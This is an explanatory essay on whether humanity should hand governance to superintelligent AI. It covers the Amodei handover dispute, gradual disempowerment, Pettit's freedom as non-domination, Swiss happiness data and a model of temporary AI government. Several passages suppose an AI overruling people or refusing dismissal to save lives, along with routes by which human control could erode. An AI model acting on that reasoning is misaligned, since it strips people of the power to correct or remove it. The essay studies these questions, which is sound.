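Critics of handover have trouble describing what should happen instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, says that apart from not building superintelligent AI, every alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last. He thinks most AI companies know that people do not want handover. In his view, the companies have no better plan, so they talk about democracy and hope that a solution will turn up, perhaps with the help of wiser AIs.

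An arrangement is unstable if whoever abandons it gains an advantage. Suppose two rival countries both require human officials to approve every military decision. If one starts letting an AI decide in seconds, the other will feel pressure to do the same. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says that organisations have prospered for decades by giving more of themselves to machines, whatever their original goals.

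The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI and keeping trustworthy systems far enough ahead to contain the rest. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but points out that it would need a limit on the pace of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, face the same difficulty. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, they propose to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also insist that developers continue to build smarter AI. A company that ignored such a limit could overtake every company that kept to it.

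Mowshowitz's argument is about what can last, and it gives no reason to think people would be happy under handover. Supporters and opponents sometimes confuse the two questions. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a future he thinks his industry has quietly accepted, in which AI takes more and more control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share the view because they sense "that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good.

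The instability would also matter less if a benevolent AI already existed. An AI strong enough to govern the world could instead enforce a treaty that left people in charge and stopped any country from cheating. This would give opponents of handover the stable alternative they lack. But the AI could overrule everyone it protected, and people would have to rely on it never to do so.

### What Amodei said and what he denied

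On November 25, 2026, Mills reported that many people at Anthropic think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. She also reported that critics associate this view with Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive and the best-known person in the dispute, though he says he is on the other side. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with discussions at the company and on Amodei's public remarks. In February he said that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical" cases. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward. But he also said there would be many cases in which people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse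 decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. Castro reports that he compared the question to old arguments that autocracy's faster decisions don't justify giving up self-government. He opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views about letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) adds that he would consider slowing or stopping some uses of AI to protect jobs, or to keep AI from developing more powerful systems on its own.

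Williams does not believe Amodei's denial. He argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. For example, Parekh says that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, spoke in 2025 of expecting a "handoff". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. Critics also cite a 2023 Anthropic slide that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval and points out that the words were not Amodei's. He finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public.

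The public record seems to support the denial more than the accusation. Most of the remarks concern tasks, and someone can want AI to perform surgery without wanting it to write laws. Brown's expectation is not an endorsement, and it is not Amodei's. The best evidence for Williams is the passage about distributing resources, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but Amodei offered that idea only as a possibility. Both sides also have commercial motives. Anthropic had listed its shares the week before and had good reason to disown an unpopular idea, while some of the executives criticising the idea run competing companies.

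### Losing control one task at a time

An AI that does enough of a government's tasks may end up governing. For example, a town might start by having an AI recommend which planning applications to approve, while officials read its reasons and overrule it in one case out of ten. A few years later they might overrule it in one case out of a thousand, usually by mistake, so the town stops replacing officials who retire. Eventually nobody in the town could do the job without the AI, even though nobody ever voted to let it control planning.

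Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen to a whole society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, who can strike, refuse to fight or do their jobs badly. If AI replaced people in all these roles, institutions would lose much of their reason to respond to what people want, even without a coup or malicious AI. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder for people to keep it in others. For instance, companies that no longer needed workers could use their profits to lobby for laws that suited them.

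Oil states are a partial precedent. A government funded by oil has less need to keep taxpayers content, and many such governments are autocratic. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. This suggests that good institutions can outlast the need for people's labour, at least for some decades. But Norwegians still staff their own ministries and army, which they might not do in a society run by AI.

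Ordinary people would also find it harder to supervise work they no longer did themselves. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose greatest fear is that within twenty years no human will understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is going on. AI companies are already giving much of their own work to AI. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said when it listed its shares that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September. Amodei does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive models entirely on its own, but he has not said where the limit should be.

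If the AI were benevolent, people might not suffer from losing their bargaining power. The AI would look after them because it cared about them, and would continue to when it no longer needed anything from them.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks people would lose their freedom in this exchange, however well the AI treated them. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that freedom requires non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's choices at will. One common view holds that a person is free as long as nobody interferes with her. Pettit objects that this makes the slave of a sufficiently kindly master free, because the master never gives an order or raises a hand. The master could still interfere whenever he liked, so the slave does as he pleases only with the master's permission.

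Domination does harm even when the master is kind. A slave has reason to keep his master in a good mood, so he may laugh at the master's jokes and keep quiet about the master's faults. Pettit later proposed testing whether people are free in relation to each other by asking whether they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

Pettit thinks laws can interfere with people without dominating them. In his view, citizens remain free under a law if they share equally in controlling the government that makes it and can challenge that government's decisions. By this standard, people could use an AI for much public work and remain free, provided they could check its decisions and dismiss it. They could not be free under Alexander's "God" version, even if the AI never made a decision they disliked.

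Matthew Kramer, another philosopher, disagrees. He imagines a gentle giant who could subdue his whole community but would hate to do so and prefers to live alone in the hills. The giant is extremely unlikely ever to interfere, so Kramer thinks his neighbours lose hardly any freedom because of him. On this view, the kindly master is a threat mainly because real masters lose their tempers, run short of money or leave their slaves to a cruel son. An AI that was certain to remain benevolent would pose none of these dangers.

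Kramer's example of the giant shows that power alone may not make people unfree. But the giant leaves his neighbours to run their own affairs, whereas an AI government would set taxes, allocate land and decide what schools teach. People would have to obey these decisions without any control over them. An AI that only guarded people against violence and theft, and rarely had to act, would be more like the giant and so easier to defend.

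Some of the usual harms of domination might also disappear. Nobody would gain by flattering an AI that gave everyone the same hearing. People might also dominate each other less, because a woman with a secure income and access to an incorruptible court would not have to put up with a bullying employer or husband. For her, a handover could bring more freedom at home and at work, in exchange for a share in government that she may never have used. Pettit could answer that a democratic government could use AI to give her the same income and court.

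### Does having a say make lives better?

Another reply to Pettit is that each person would lose almost nothing if the AI took over, because most people have almost no influence over their governments now. A citizen of a large country may vote all her life without changing the result of a national election, and people under a dictator don't have even the chance to change one.

This reasoning leaves out what people can do together. Each voter has a tiny share of control, but together voters can remove a government, and they would lose that power if they all gave up their shares. Many people also have much more influence locally, on a school's governing body or a residents' committee, where a dozen people may settle a question. The reasoning is strongest for people who live under dictators, because they have little self-government to lose and a benevolent AI would probably govern them much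 better.

The answer depends partly on whether self-government is valuable only for its results. On an instrumental view, people should rule themselves because rulers they cannot dismiss tend to neglect or rob them. That reason disappears if the AI is benevolent and competent. Mill's argument that people know their own interests best also grows weaker as AI improves. But if self-government is itself part of a good life, it remains valuable however well an AI governs.

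Taking part in running a community seems to be part of flourishing, not only a means to it, at least for people who care about it. For example, two towns might have identical parks, schools and taxes. In the first, residents argued for years about the park, compromised, and planted some of the trees themselves. In the second, an AI predicted what the first town's residents would choose and built it overnight. The second town's residents got their park sooner and were spared many dull meetings, but the first town's residents can say that they made theirs, which no planner could have given them.

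Many people don't care about politics, and someone can live an excellent life absorbed in music and family without ever attending a meeting, so political activity can't be a necessary part of flourishing. Those who enjoy it could also find some of the same satisfaction in running a choir. A better candidate for a necessary part is the standing that even an inactive citizen has. If the council proposes to close the musician's concert hall, she can go to a meeting, and officials have to take account of people who might. Under a permanent AI government she could complain, and the AI might listen more patiently than any council, but she and her neighbours could not force it to change its decision.

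There is a little evidence on whether such standing makes people happier. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer (2000), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, compared more than 6,000 residents of Switzerland, where some cantons give citizens much more power to propose laws and call referendums than others. People in the more democratic cantons were more satisfied with their lives. Foreign residents, who live under the same policies but cannot vote, benefited less, which suggests that citizens valued having a say as well as the policies that resulted. But David Dorn and colleagues (2008) found no robust link in later Swiss data once they allowed for cultural differences between regions. All these people lived in a democracy, so neither study can show how citizens would feel about losing their votes altogether.

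A survey might not detect the loss of freedom. People can feel autonomous without having alternatives, so citizens who agreed with everything the AI did could feel as free as anyone, as the contented slave of a kindly master might. If Pettit is right, they would be mistaken to think they were free, though a hedonist would say they had lost nothing that mattered.

### Keeping arrangements temporary

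A society that wanted the benefits of AI government might be able to adopt it temporarily. William MacAskill, co-author of *No Easy Eutopia*, wants to avoid lock-in, a state of society that its members can no longer change. He would make early arrangements explicitly temporary, so that an institution created in response to advanced AI would expire unless people renewed it. Part of his reason is that even a rich and happy society could contain a serious moral mistake that nobody had noticed. A competent AI could also be wrong about what is good.

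A simple model shows what a review could be worth. Suppose human government scores 0 points a year. AI government scores 10 a year if the AI's account of the good is right and −40 if it is wrong, and there is a 90 per cent chance that it is right. After ten years people vote once on whether to keep the AI for the rest of the century or return to human government.

| Arrangement | Expected total over 100 years |
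|---|---|
| AI government is permanent | 500 |
| People vote and always judge correctly | 860 |
| People vote but never notice that the AI is wrong | 500 |
| People always dismiss a bad AI, but also dismiss a good one half the time | 455 |

With permanent AI government, the expected total is 500 (90 per cent of 1,000 minus 10 per cent of 4,000). A reliable vote limits the damage from a bad AI to ten years, which raises the expected total to 860. But the vote doesn't help if people have grown used to the AI's mistake. The vote does harm if they would dismiss a good AI more than about 44 per cent of the time. The model measures only results, so someone who values self-government for its own sake would want the vote even if it made the results somewhat worse.

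The model also assumes that people could take power back. Roman dictators were meant to hold office for no more than six months, and for centuries they gave it up. Sulla then took the office without a time limit, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life. A benevolent AI would not seize power, but after thirty years of AI government, few people would remember how to run a tax office or a power grid, and they might depend on the AI so heavily that they had no choice but to renew its term.

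To keep a real choice about whether an AI governs it, a society would have to prepare for the possibility of dismissing the AI. Airlines have pilots practise flying without the autopilot, and a city could similarly run some of its services without AI for a month each year. People would need sources of information that the AI did not control, and somebody would need the power to enforce the result of a vote on whether to keep it. Services would be worse during the practice months, and some hospital patients might die who would otherwise have lived. A society might therefore exempt its hospitals, but they would then be the services most dependent on the AI, and dismissing it would do the most harm there.

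The AI would have to accept dismissal. Suppose a country votes to end its AI government, knowing that hospitals and roads will become more dangerous. If the AI stays in office to save those lives, its authority was never temporary. If it steps down, some people, including some who voted to keep it, will die because their fellow citizens wanted to govern themselves.
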